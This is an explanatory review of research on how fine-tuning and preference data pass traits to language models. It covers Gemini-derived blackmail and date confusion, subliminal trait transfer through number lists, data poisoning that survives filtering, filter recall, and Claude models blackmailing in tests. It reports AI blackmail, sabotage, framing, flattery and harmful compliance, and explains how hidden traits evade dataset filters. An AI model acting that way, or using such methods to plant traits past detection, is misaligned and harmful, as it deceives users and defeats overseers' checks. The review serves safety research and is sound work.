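| Possible reason | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter and teach stronger forms of it | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning: the teacher passes on the trait through unrelated data | Weakened, because this is thought to need a shared starting point, and teacher and student had different ones |
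| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, so it adopts a Gemini persona it knows from pretraining | Simple versions weakened, because the three traits responded differently |
| The remaining responses fit a persona that has the trait, so the model infers the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| The SFT prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, because changing only the responses changed the traits |
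| Certain prompts distort what the model learns, even with good responses | Weakened for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Weakened, because Olmo's responses removed the traits |

Distress may still come from gaps in what the prompts cover, or from frustrating exchanges that occur only in Gemini's own SFT data. Date confusion may not be unique to Gemini. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post described a quick test in which the output of Google's open Gemma models showed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model's did.

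### The same prompts, swapped and dropped

The most informative groups were the 540 prompts that led either teacher to play a role and the 734 that led either teacher to mention a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to the 540 role-play prompts with Olmo's removed blackmail, even though Gemini's responses to the other 9,460 prompts stayed in the data. Replacing the responses to the 734 date prompts removed date confusion. Dropping the same prompts instead had almost no effect in either case.

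A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance of blackmail depends on an average over the training responses, in which role-play examples count 100 times as much as others because they are more like the test. A Gemini response counts as 1 and an Olmo response as 0:

tendency = (100 × Gemini role-play responses + other Gemini responses) / (100 × all role-play responses + all other responses)

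The factor of 100 is made up, but the pattern matches what the researchers observed:

| Role-play prompts (540) | Other prompts (9,460) | Blackmail observed? | Tendency in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Gemini responses | Yes | 100% |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | No | 15% |
| Dropped | Gemini responses | Yes | 100% |
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Yes | 85% |
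| Dropped | Olmo responses | No | 0% |

Removing the role-play prompts has no effect in this model because the remaining responses all come from Gemini, so the average stays the same. The misalignment caused by bad career advice followed a similar rule.

Google DeepMind calls the role-play responses both sufficient and necessary for blackmail. Only the swap test supports calling them necessary, because the model still blackmails when they are left out and not replaced. A swap, like the rewriting in Luo and colleagues' experiments, gives the model different examples to learn from, and these can override a tendency that the rest of the data supports.

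The simple model fits less well in other cases. When the researchers mixed the two teachers' responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as an average would. Blackmail was noisier, and a small share of Gemini responses seemed to be enough to produce much of the effect. Almost every group of prompts they tried affected blackmail. One group was 89 prompts from a safety dataset that one of the teachers had refused, less than 1% of the data. Using Gemini's responses for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest still increased blackmail.

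So it looks like many different sets of Gemini responses can produce blackmail. The researchers suggest that Gemini tends to play along with fictional roles, and that the student learns this tendency and treats the blackmail scenario as another role. But the other groups also had an effect, which makes role-play less convincing as the whole explanation. Date confusion had a more specific source, since only the date prompts affected it more than their number would predict.

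### A harmful behavior that filtering did reduce

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) had more success tracing a behavior that appeared during OLMo 2 7B's preference training. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests. After preference training, it complied with them only when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. When one request included such an instruction, the preference-trained model complied 95% of the time. It never complied without the instruction, and the SFT model never complied in either case.

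In the method used, direct preference optimization (DPO), each training example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives a response, and p₀ the probability that the model gave it before this stage. DPO computes

margin = log[p(accepted) / p₀(accepted)] − log[p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. The loss falls as the margin rises, so each pair pushes the model toward the accepted response and away from the rejected one. Deleting a pair removes that push, while exchanging its labels reverses it.

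To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful requests that only the preference-trained model answered, and only with the formatting instruction. They computed the average difference in internal activity between its harmful answers and the earlier model's refusals. A training pair scored high if its accepted and rejected responses differed in the same direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response typically complied with an offensive or explicit request, and the rejected one refused it.

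They then changed the data in three ways, repeated the preference training, and tested the models on 120 requests from real users, with 100 answers to each:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Exchange the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Delete every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

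The deleted pairs were only 8% of the data. Deleting pairs picked by a language-model judge or a gradient method also reduced the behavior. Both methods did better than the probe when few pairs were deleted, but the probe did best when 30,000 were deleted. Deletion barely changed scores on math and instruction following, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests. Relabeling also slightly lowered its math score.

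The bottom row is not directly comparable with the other two. Twenty models wrote the responses, and if they appeared equally often, removing every pair that includes a response from any of four models would delete about 37% of the data. Different ranking methods picked different sets of four, so the evidence doesn't clearly show that responses from four particular models caused the unwanted behavior.

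Probably nobody intended the bad pairs to reward harmful answers. GPT-4o graded the candidate responses against a rubric. The highest-scoring one became the accepted response, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. A harmful answer that carefully followed the formatting instruction may have outscored a refusal. The dataset also contained pairs that rewarded refusing harmful requests, but these were not enough to prevent the behavior.

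### Newly taught or already available

The clearest difference between this success and the failures is how the model behaved before that training stage. OLMo 2 had refused the harmful requests after SFT, so it largely went back to refusing once the pairs responsible for its compliance were removed. OLMo 3 seems to have already had a persona that discusses both sides and leans liberal. Deleting examples of those habits left plenty of other data that encouraged the same persona. Gemini's remaining responses may likewise have fitted a persona willing to blackmail.

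"Newly taught" here refers to a tendency rather than an ability. The earlier model could already comply with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, but normally didn't. It began to do so when Xiao and Aranguri added the direction they had found to its internal activity.

The three studies differ in other ways that could explain the results. Preference pairs contrast two responses, while SFT examples contain only one. The harmful compliance was also a narrow behavior with a clear cue, whereas most of the habits in OLMo 3 were broad. Comparing several behaviors within one dataset avoids some of these differences.

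Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that preference training on Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3, weakened refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They saw the same in a 70-billion-weight model. Ai2 (2026), which made the dataset, attributes part of the change to pairs whose preferred response complied with a harmful request. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) reports that many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse, and that a model trained on the corrected data refused again.

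Other behaviors in the same dataset were harder to change. One group of preference pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the examples they could identify, but preference training still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier SFT data. In their view, the model already had the tendency, and other pairs that encouraged fan fiction strengthened it.

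Flattery is another example. The model scored high on general tests of flattery before preference training, which barely changed the scores. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a penalty for flattery from the training signal, but even a large penalty only kept flattery at about its level after supervised fine-tuning, while accuracy on other tasks began to fall. Changing preference training did little to remove flattery that the model had already learned at an earlier stage.

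These results support the distinction between newly taught and already available behavior, but they don't show that new behaviors are always easy to filter. Preference training also taught the model to add invented web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and the best intervention only partly reduced this behavior. The validation of feelings in OLMo 3 is another exception.

The data left after filtering may matter as much as whether the behavior is new. *where do llm values come from* compared training OLMo's SFT model on a set of real user conversations with training it on only the half that the paper's method scored as safer. Training on that half made the model safer than training on the full set, presumably because it left out examples that made the model less safe. The paper also found that a 1% sample of a dataset predicted changes in values about as well as the whole dataset, which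 suggests that the signal was spread widely.

This makes an influence ranking easy to misread. As *where do llm values come from* points out, every behavior has a highest-ranked example, whether its cause is concentrated or diffuse. It also has a lowest-ranked example, which may teach the opposite, and the ranking doesn't explain why the model learned the behavior rather than its opposite.

Filtering can have little benefit when nobody has planted bad examples in the data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,000 ordinary conversations. A model read the dataset and predicted which kinds of misbehavior it would cause, and a classifier used those predictions to remove suspicious conversations. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered data added less misalignment than the unfiltered data in all four models, but filtering did not consistently beat deleting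 the same number of conversations at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A trait could survive filtering because mild examples of it remain in the data, or because the remaining data imply a persona that has it. Google DeepMind could not distinguish between these explanations, or identify which of the remaining examples caused blackmail and date confusion in the new model.

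## Can a trait spread through data in which no example looks harmful?

The responsible examples are especially hard to find in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

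1. A system prompt gives one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait. For example, it tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every response that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A second copy, the student, trains on these lists without the system prompt. The researchers then ask it about its favorite animal.

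Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the experiment with five animals and with a misaligned teacher. The table gives the share of answers that named the animal, or that a judge model rated as misaligned, averaged over three training runs:

| Teacher's trait | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
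| Owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Cats | 1.7% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tigers | 7.9% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Misaligned | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The misaligned teacher is the most worrying case, because the Qwen student trained only on numbers yet gave misaligned answers to almost 30% of open-ended questions. But the effect is inconsistent. Llama picked up only the preference for owls. In Qwen, the standard deviation for tigers was 25.9 percentage points, larger than the average. A second set of Qwen results in the same paper shows rates of only 15.4% for owls and 8.7% for dogs, and the dog rate is lower than before training.

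### Why imitation can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of it in one formula. Let training move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of slopes that shows how each output on the student's training data responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one small step of imitation moves the student's weights by

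step = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the step size. To check whether this step goes toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ, entry by entry, and add the products:

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student imitates. If the teacher's change came from a small training step that lowered some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, even if the student imitates the teacher only on unrelated data.

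Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number lists is 3a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training raises the teacher's a by 0.1 and its b by 0.2, so its number output rises by 0.5. To match this, the student changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the output, so a rises by 0.15 and b by 0.05. The student gains a quarter of the teacher's new preference for owls by training on numbers.

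The guarantee covers the teacher's overall change, not each trait separately. If training had instead lowered the teacher's a by 0.1, the teacher's number output would have fallen by 0.1, and the student's liking for owls would have dropped slightly even though the teacher's rose.

The theorem also covers only one small step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many steps of training in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, which did not represent any digit, on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

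At each step, they compared the direction that improved the copying with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means identical, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the shared part from each update, the student copied the teacher just as well, but its digit recognition fell to 10%. So a very slight bias can account for the whole effect if it persists across steps.

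The theorem is about a teacher whose weights have changed, but in the usual experiment with number lists, the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt and has the same weights as the student. To explain these cases, we need an account of how a prompt affects the numbers a model writes.

### When transfer fails

Transfer through number lists largely fails between different models. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models each write 40,000 lists, then chose the 10,000 from each that best suited the student. Students named owls in 7% to 29% of answers when the teacher was the same model, but the rate never exceeded 2.1% when the teacher was a different model. With a misaligned Qwen teacher, 45% of a Qwen student's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.4% with a Llama teacher and none with a Gemma teacher.

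Whether a trait spreads also depends on the training method. Most experiments on open models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 weights instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose with the rank and then fell. The liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the liking for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. Even with LoRA, the effect depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Plain gradient descent fitted the training numbers about as well as Adam, a more elaborate optimizer, but didn't pass on the trait.

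Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. That may be true of number lists and language models of this size, but Kitkana and Arora trained all the weights of their small network, so the underlying mechanism doesn't require LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

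Finally, the student may show the trait only in a context like the one it was trained in. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's own default prompt. In students trained with the default prompt, applying the added weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while applying them everywhere else restored very little. A few prompt tokens can therefore control whether a trait learned from thousands of examples appears, much as a name did in the experiment where clean lists strengthened a backdoor.

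### A few tokens in each list

The cause looks diffuse because no single list matters much, but most of the signal within a list can be in a few tokens. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) looked for divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. For example, after the same numbers, an owl-loving teacher might continue with a 7 and a cat-loving one with a 4. At most positions the teachers would choose the same token, so that token can't be used to tell which teacher wrote the list.

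They tested these tokens by masking the loss, so the student still read the whole list but the loss on masked tokens didn't update its weights. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, training on the divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer, and masking them weakened it. Nief and colleagues say that masking them eliminated it. The keep-only and removal tests agree, and they help explain why filtering individual tokens worked better than filtering whole examples in the data attribution study described earlier.

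In September 2026 Liu and colleagues measured how concentrated the signal is. They used the preference gap, which compares how likely a list is with and without the trait:

gap = log P(list | prompt with the trait) − average log P(list | neutral prompts)

A list's gap is the sum of its tokens' gaps. If the owl prompt raises a token's probability from 2% to 3%, that token's gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Some lists have negative gaps, but a teacher generates its lists with the prompt in place, so their average gap must be positive if the trait affects the numbers at all.

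Ignoring sign, the five largest token gaps in each list made up on average 71% of the list's total in about 7,400 lists from a malicious teacher, and 67% in about 7,300 lists from an owl-loving one. The lists were roughly 40 tokens long, so five tokens would account for 12.5% if all the gaps were equal, and about 30% if the gaps varied at random along a bell curve.

The measurement alone doesn't show that these five tokens pass on the trait; the evidence for that comes from the masking experiments. Liu and colleagues don't give a figure for lists from a teacher without the trait, so some of the concentration may reflect how models write numbers.

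### How small gaps add up

Even the most revealing tokens in one list hardly affect the student. Suppose each list pushes the student toward owls by 0.001 on average, in arbitrary units, but the push varies from list to list with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average push grows in proportion to the number of lists, while the random variation grows only with its square root:

| Lists | Total average push | Random variation | Chance that the total favors owls |
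|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2 | over 99.9% |

The full set of lists almost certainly pushes the student toward owls, even though almost half of the lists push it away. Deleting 1,000 lists at random would lower this total push only from 10 to 9.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern. A list's gap barely predicted how far a single update on that list moved the student toward the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated with its student's total movement at 0.77 to 0.85. Some of this increase is automatic because averaging reduces noise. Each group also had only one training run.

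They also split 60,000 lists from a misaligned Qwen teacher into six equal groups by gap and trained students on one group each. From the highest-gap group to the lowest, the students gave misaligned answers 36%, 41%, 33%, 13%, 16% and 0% of the time. Training on 10,000 random lists gave 31%. The lists differ in strength but are also redundant. Any of the top three groups alone produced a rate of 33% or more, so deleting only the strongest sixth would probably achieve little.

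### Transfer to related traits

The student doesn't always acquire the same trait as its teacher. In October 2026 Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, reported that a teacher whose favorite color was emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. They gave teachers one of 30 colors, animals or cities as a favorite, then measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers:

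transfer from z to z′ = average over questions of log [ P(z′ after training) / P(z′ before training) ]

The teacher's favorite answer gained the most in 24.7% of cases, about seven times the 3.3% expected if all 30 answers were equally likely to gain most. Gains were also larger for answers from the same group as the favorite, such as colors of a similar hue. This held in all 30 conditions tested, which covered several models and several kinds of data, including numbers, math solutions and Python code.

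Early in training, students shifted toward a group of related traits, and the differences between those traits emerged later. A developer who tests a student only for its teacher's known trait could therefore miss the largest change. Zhao and Zhong studied only preferences of this kind, with teachers and students that started from the same model, so we don't know whether a teacher's harmful trait would shift students toward related traits in the same way.

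### Selecting data instead of writing it

A trait can also spread through examples selected from an existing dataset, rather than written by a teacher. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) ranked existing preference pairs by how much a system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, increased a model's preference for the accepted response over the rejected one. A student trained without the prompt on the highest-ranked pairs answered in Spanish, although the original data contained no Spanish. Other selections gave students a favorite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. The researchers first removed examples directly related to the target behavior, according to lecture notes on this work by Syla and Li (2026).

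Their explanation treats each prompt and each training example as a list of numbers, or vector. The log-probability of a response is then approximately a product of two vectors:

log P(response | system prompt, question) ≈ φ(system prompt) · ψ(question, response)

The effect of a system prompt is a direction in this space, and almost every example points very slightly toward or away from it. In an ordinary dataset, these small influences mostly cancel out. Choosing examples that point toward it makes their influences add up, and the student trained on them acts as if it had the prompt.

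The earlier illustration shows how little each example has to contribute. Suppose 100,000 ordinary examples have pushes that average zero, with the same standard deviation of 0.02, and a score has a correlation of only 0.1 with the true push. The 10,000 examples with the highest scores then push the student by an average of 0.0035 each, but by 35 in total, more than three times the total push from the owl lists in the table.

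Liu and colleagues report a similar case with lists of numbers. They took lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher and ranked them by the preference gap for owls. The student trained on the top sixth named owls in 15.7% of its answers, compared with 0.1% for the student trained on the bottom sixth. Because all the lists came from the cat-loving teacher, the selection determined which trait the student acquired.

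Unlike number lists, the selected pairs worked across different model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed this for flattery and misalignment, which increased in every student it tested, compared with both the original model and training on random pairs. A difference in starting weights therefore doesn't rule out every kind of hidden signal, although Google DeepMind treated it as evidence against subliminal learning as the source of Gemini's blackmail. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden preferences can survive dataset filtering. Their strength depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, whereas the effect in the 250-document experiment depended on the number of poisoned examples.

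### Is the signal just faint meaning?

The data may express the trait, but too faintly for most people to notice. For example, a patriotic teacher model might choose slightly different words or examples even when it never mentions its country. If the trait spreads this way, different models should be able to learn it from the data, they should still learn it after the data are reworded, and a skilled enough reader should be able to identify it.

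Number lists fail the first two tests. Other models hardly learn from them, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that small changes, such as shuffling the numbers, destroy the signal. It compares the teacher to a random network. Only a student with the same internal structure can trace such a network's outputs back to the bias that produced them. The spread from emerald to green is not evidence that the numbers carry meaning either, because the model may represent the two colors similarly.

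Faint meaning better explains how traits spread through ordinary text. Selected preference pairs affect different models in the same way, as we would expect if the signal were in associations that all the models share. Strong readers can also predict some hidden effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) tested readers on 64 datasets that change a model's behavior in ways their contents don't obviously suggest. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers correctly picked out a behavior that the data induced, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model did so in 86%.

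Recognizing an effect from a short list is easier than naming it unprompted. In a small test reported in the discussion of *Subliminal learning across models*, Claude named the hidden target in one of three cases when it was told that a dataset might be poisoned but was told nothing about subliminal learning.

A trait may also be detectable in a whole dataset when it isn't detectable in any one example. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that searches for the system prompt that best accounts for a set of preference pairs. The method recovered the hidden trait from the selected pairs but almost always returned a generic prompt when given random pairs.

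## When does filtering training data prevent unsafe behavior, and what works when it does not?

Filters that check training examples one at a time can miss hidden traits like these, but they can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They have worked less well against dispositions, which are a model's tendencies to act in certain ways, such as deceiving its users.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, offer a hypothesis about why filtering works in some cases and not others. Their filter durably removed knowledge related to biological weapons, but in two earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model doesn't need precise facts to be toxic or to try to comply with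 a harmful request, so it can learn these tendencies from many kinds of text. The hypothesis fits most of the evidence below.

### Keeping knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on biological threats and checked every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed, and the strong version of the filter deleted the rest. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents from the last stage of training, and deleted 5% of that stage's documents instead of 9%. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

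The test used questions about related but fairly harmless biology, to avoid using real weapons knowledge. The unfiltered model answered about half of the four-option questions correctly. When the format prevented the models from using clues in the list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

The filter's main advantage is that it is hard to undo. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, which often defeats earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Good training text may be harder to get, since the dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

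Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it represents an unwanted topic, prevented this. No defense they tested withstood further training combined with supplied text. Filtering therefore offers less protection when an agent can search the web for the information removed from its training data.

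### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document on a harmless subject can contain a few dangerous sentences. Deleting the document loses its harmless text, and keeping it leaves the dangerous sentences in the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the tokens, so the model could not read them either.

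For the largest model, hiding medical tokens during training worsened its predictions of medical text as much as cutting an unfiltered model's training compute by a factor of 7,000. Filtering out whole documents was equivalent to a cut by a factor of about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The largest model with hidden tokens scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, but no worse on other subjects.

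Removing knowledge does not necessarily make a model harder to control. After the same training to refuse medical questions, the model with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The training worked poorly on the model trained on filtered documents, which refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

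However, when Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A more aggressive filter can compensate for a poor classifier, because it removes nearly all the unwanted text and a large model can learn other subjects from what is left. But the more aggressive filter also lowers the model's performance on those subjects.

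Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a medium-sized model from scratch. Its accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the advantage over guessing:

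1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so this is a weak test of what filtering could do for a stronger one.

They also compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best one was a large model prompted with a description of harmful content. But when they added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the combined filter slightly increased the trained model's score on harmful questions, possibly because real web pages differ from the artificial test documents.

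Developers already use such filters. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which describes filtering its pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Anthropic describes a different approach that stores dangerous knowledge in parts of the model that can be switched off, but acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

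### Filtering what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could behave badly because it has read so many stories about AI behaving badly. They used the same unfiltered baseline model as O'Brien and colleagues. They trained one new model on data without most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they kept the original data and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

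They then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. They had written the added documents about the situations in some of these questions and kept the rest as a separate test. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Separate test |
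|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and combining the two worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The filter also removed neutral and favorable text about AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing unfavorable text. The model chose between two actions, so random guessing would produce the misaligned one half the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45% of the time, which may reflect the lack of a clear preference more than a bad disposition. That would explain why adding good examples worked better than filtering.

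The advantage persisted after fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad behavior was also better aligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may more easily correct a behavior that the model has already learned to represent.

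Adding the good documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, and it didn't protect models against emergent misalignment from later training on narrow bad data. Each condition had only one training run, and the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting as an agent.

### How much must a filter catch?

A filter's recall is the share of bad examples that it catches. If the data contain N bad examples and k are enough to cause the behavior, then a filter with recall r leaves N(1 − r) of them. To leave fewer than k, it needs

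r > 1 − k/N

For example, if an attacker plants 1,000 documents and 250 are enough, as in the pretraining experiment on gibberish, a filter that catches 70% leaves 300 and the attack still works. The required recall rises with the number of bad examples:

| Bad examples in the data | Enough to cause the behavior | Recall must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 planted documents | 250 | 75% |
| 5,900 pieces of bad advice | 295 (5%) | 95% |
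| 100,000 planted documents | 250 | 99.75% |

If the filter caught each document independently, a small margin would be enough. At 80% recall, about 200 of the 1,000 planted documents would remain, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than about 25. But an attacker can write all the documents in a similar style, and a filter that misses one will probably miss most of them.

The medical filter shows how recall can be high enough to limit a model's knowledge but too low to prevent a disposition. Its classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, and if the two were equal, each would be about 89%. Filtering made the model much worse at medicine, because a model knows less about a subject when it reads less about it. A filter with 89% recall would leave 649 of the 5,900 pieces of bad advice,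 more than twice as many as are needed to produce the disposition.

A filter that catches nearly all the unsafe data will usually delete some harmless data too, which may be acceptable. Pan and colleagues hid 97 unsafe examples among 41,573 ordinary ones. A filter that caught all 97 and wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary examples would delete 416 harmless ones. These would make up more than 80% of what it removed, but 99% of the ordinary data would remain. The mixture also contained 127 harmful requests with safe responses, which teach the model to refuse. A crude filter that deleted every example on a harmful topic would remove these too.

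The formula also treats k as fixed, but k depends on the rest of the data. The 5% figure comes from training on only 295 pieces of bad advice. After filtering a real dataset, the same 295 would be mixed with thousands of good examples, which might weaken their effect, as ordinary conversations weakened the effect of the risky financial advice. Filtering can therefore work without meeting the 95% requirement, as it did in the half-benign datasets of Kowal and colleagues.

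Adding good data can also bring out unwanted behavior. In the experiment with number lists, the model answered in German only after the researchers added clean examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversations, and found that misalignment on some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code, then fell as the share rose further. They trained six models at several of the shares to check whether this was due to chance. A filter that removes only part of the bad data could therefore make some answers worse.

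### What no single example reveals

Even very careful filtering can miss a trait spread thinly over a dataset. To make the data for *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues had a model answer ordinary prompts while secretly favoring a target such as the United Kingdom. They discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target, including indirect ones such as "sterling". A language model that had been told how the attack worked then read each remaining answer three times, and they discarded the answer if any reading detected even slight favorable sentiment. Training on the remaining answers could still pass on the preference.

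Influence scores don't solve this problem, because they also rate each example separately and can't show how examples interact, a limitation Paulo and colleagues note in their own method.

Unsafe behavior may also come from something missing from the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in tests. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses, rather than that training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. In an unfamiliar situation, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in dramatic stories.

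Two findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was tied to the Claude character. Further reinforcement learning also improved a baseline model's behavior, whereas we would expect it to make the behavior worse if reinforcement learning were the source. This evidence is indirect, and Google DeepMind's experiments weighed against a similar explanation for Gemini. If a gap in safety training is the cause, there are no bad examples to filter out.

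### Better responses and corrective examples

Replacing responses worked for Gemini where dropping the same prompts did not, and Kutasov and colleagues' experiments show how much the quality of the new responses matters. They wrote thousands of dilemmas similar to the blackmail test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that did the right thing. In a second dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behavior on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

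| Additional training | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only responses with the right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| Advice to users, with rewritten responses | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

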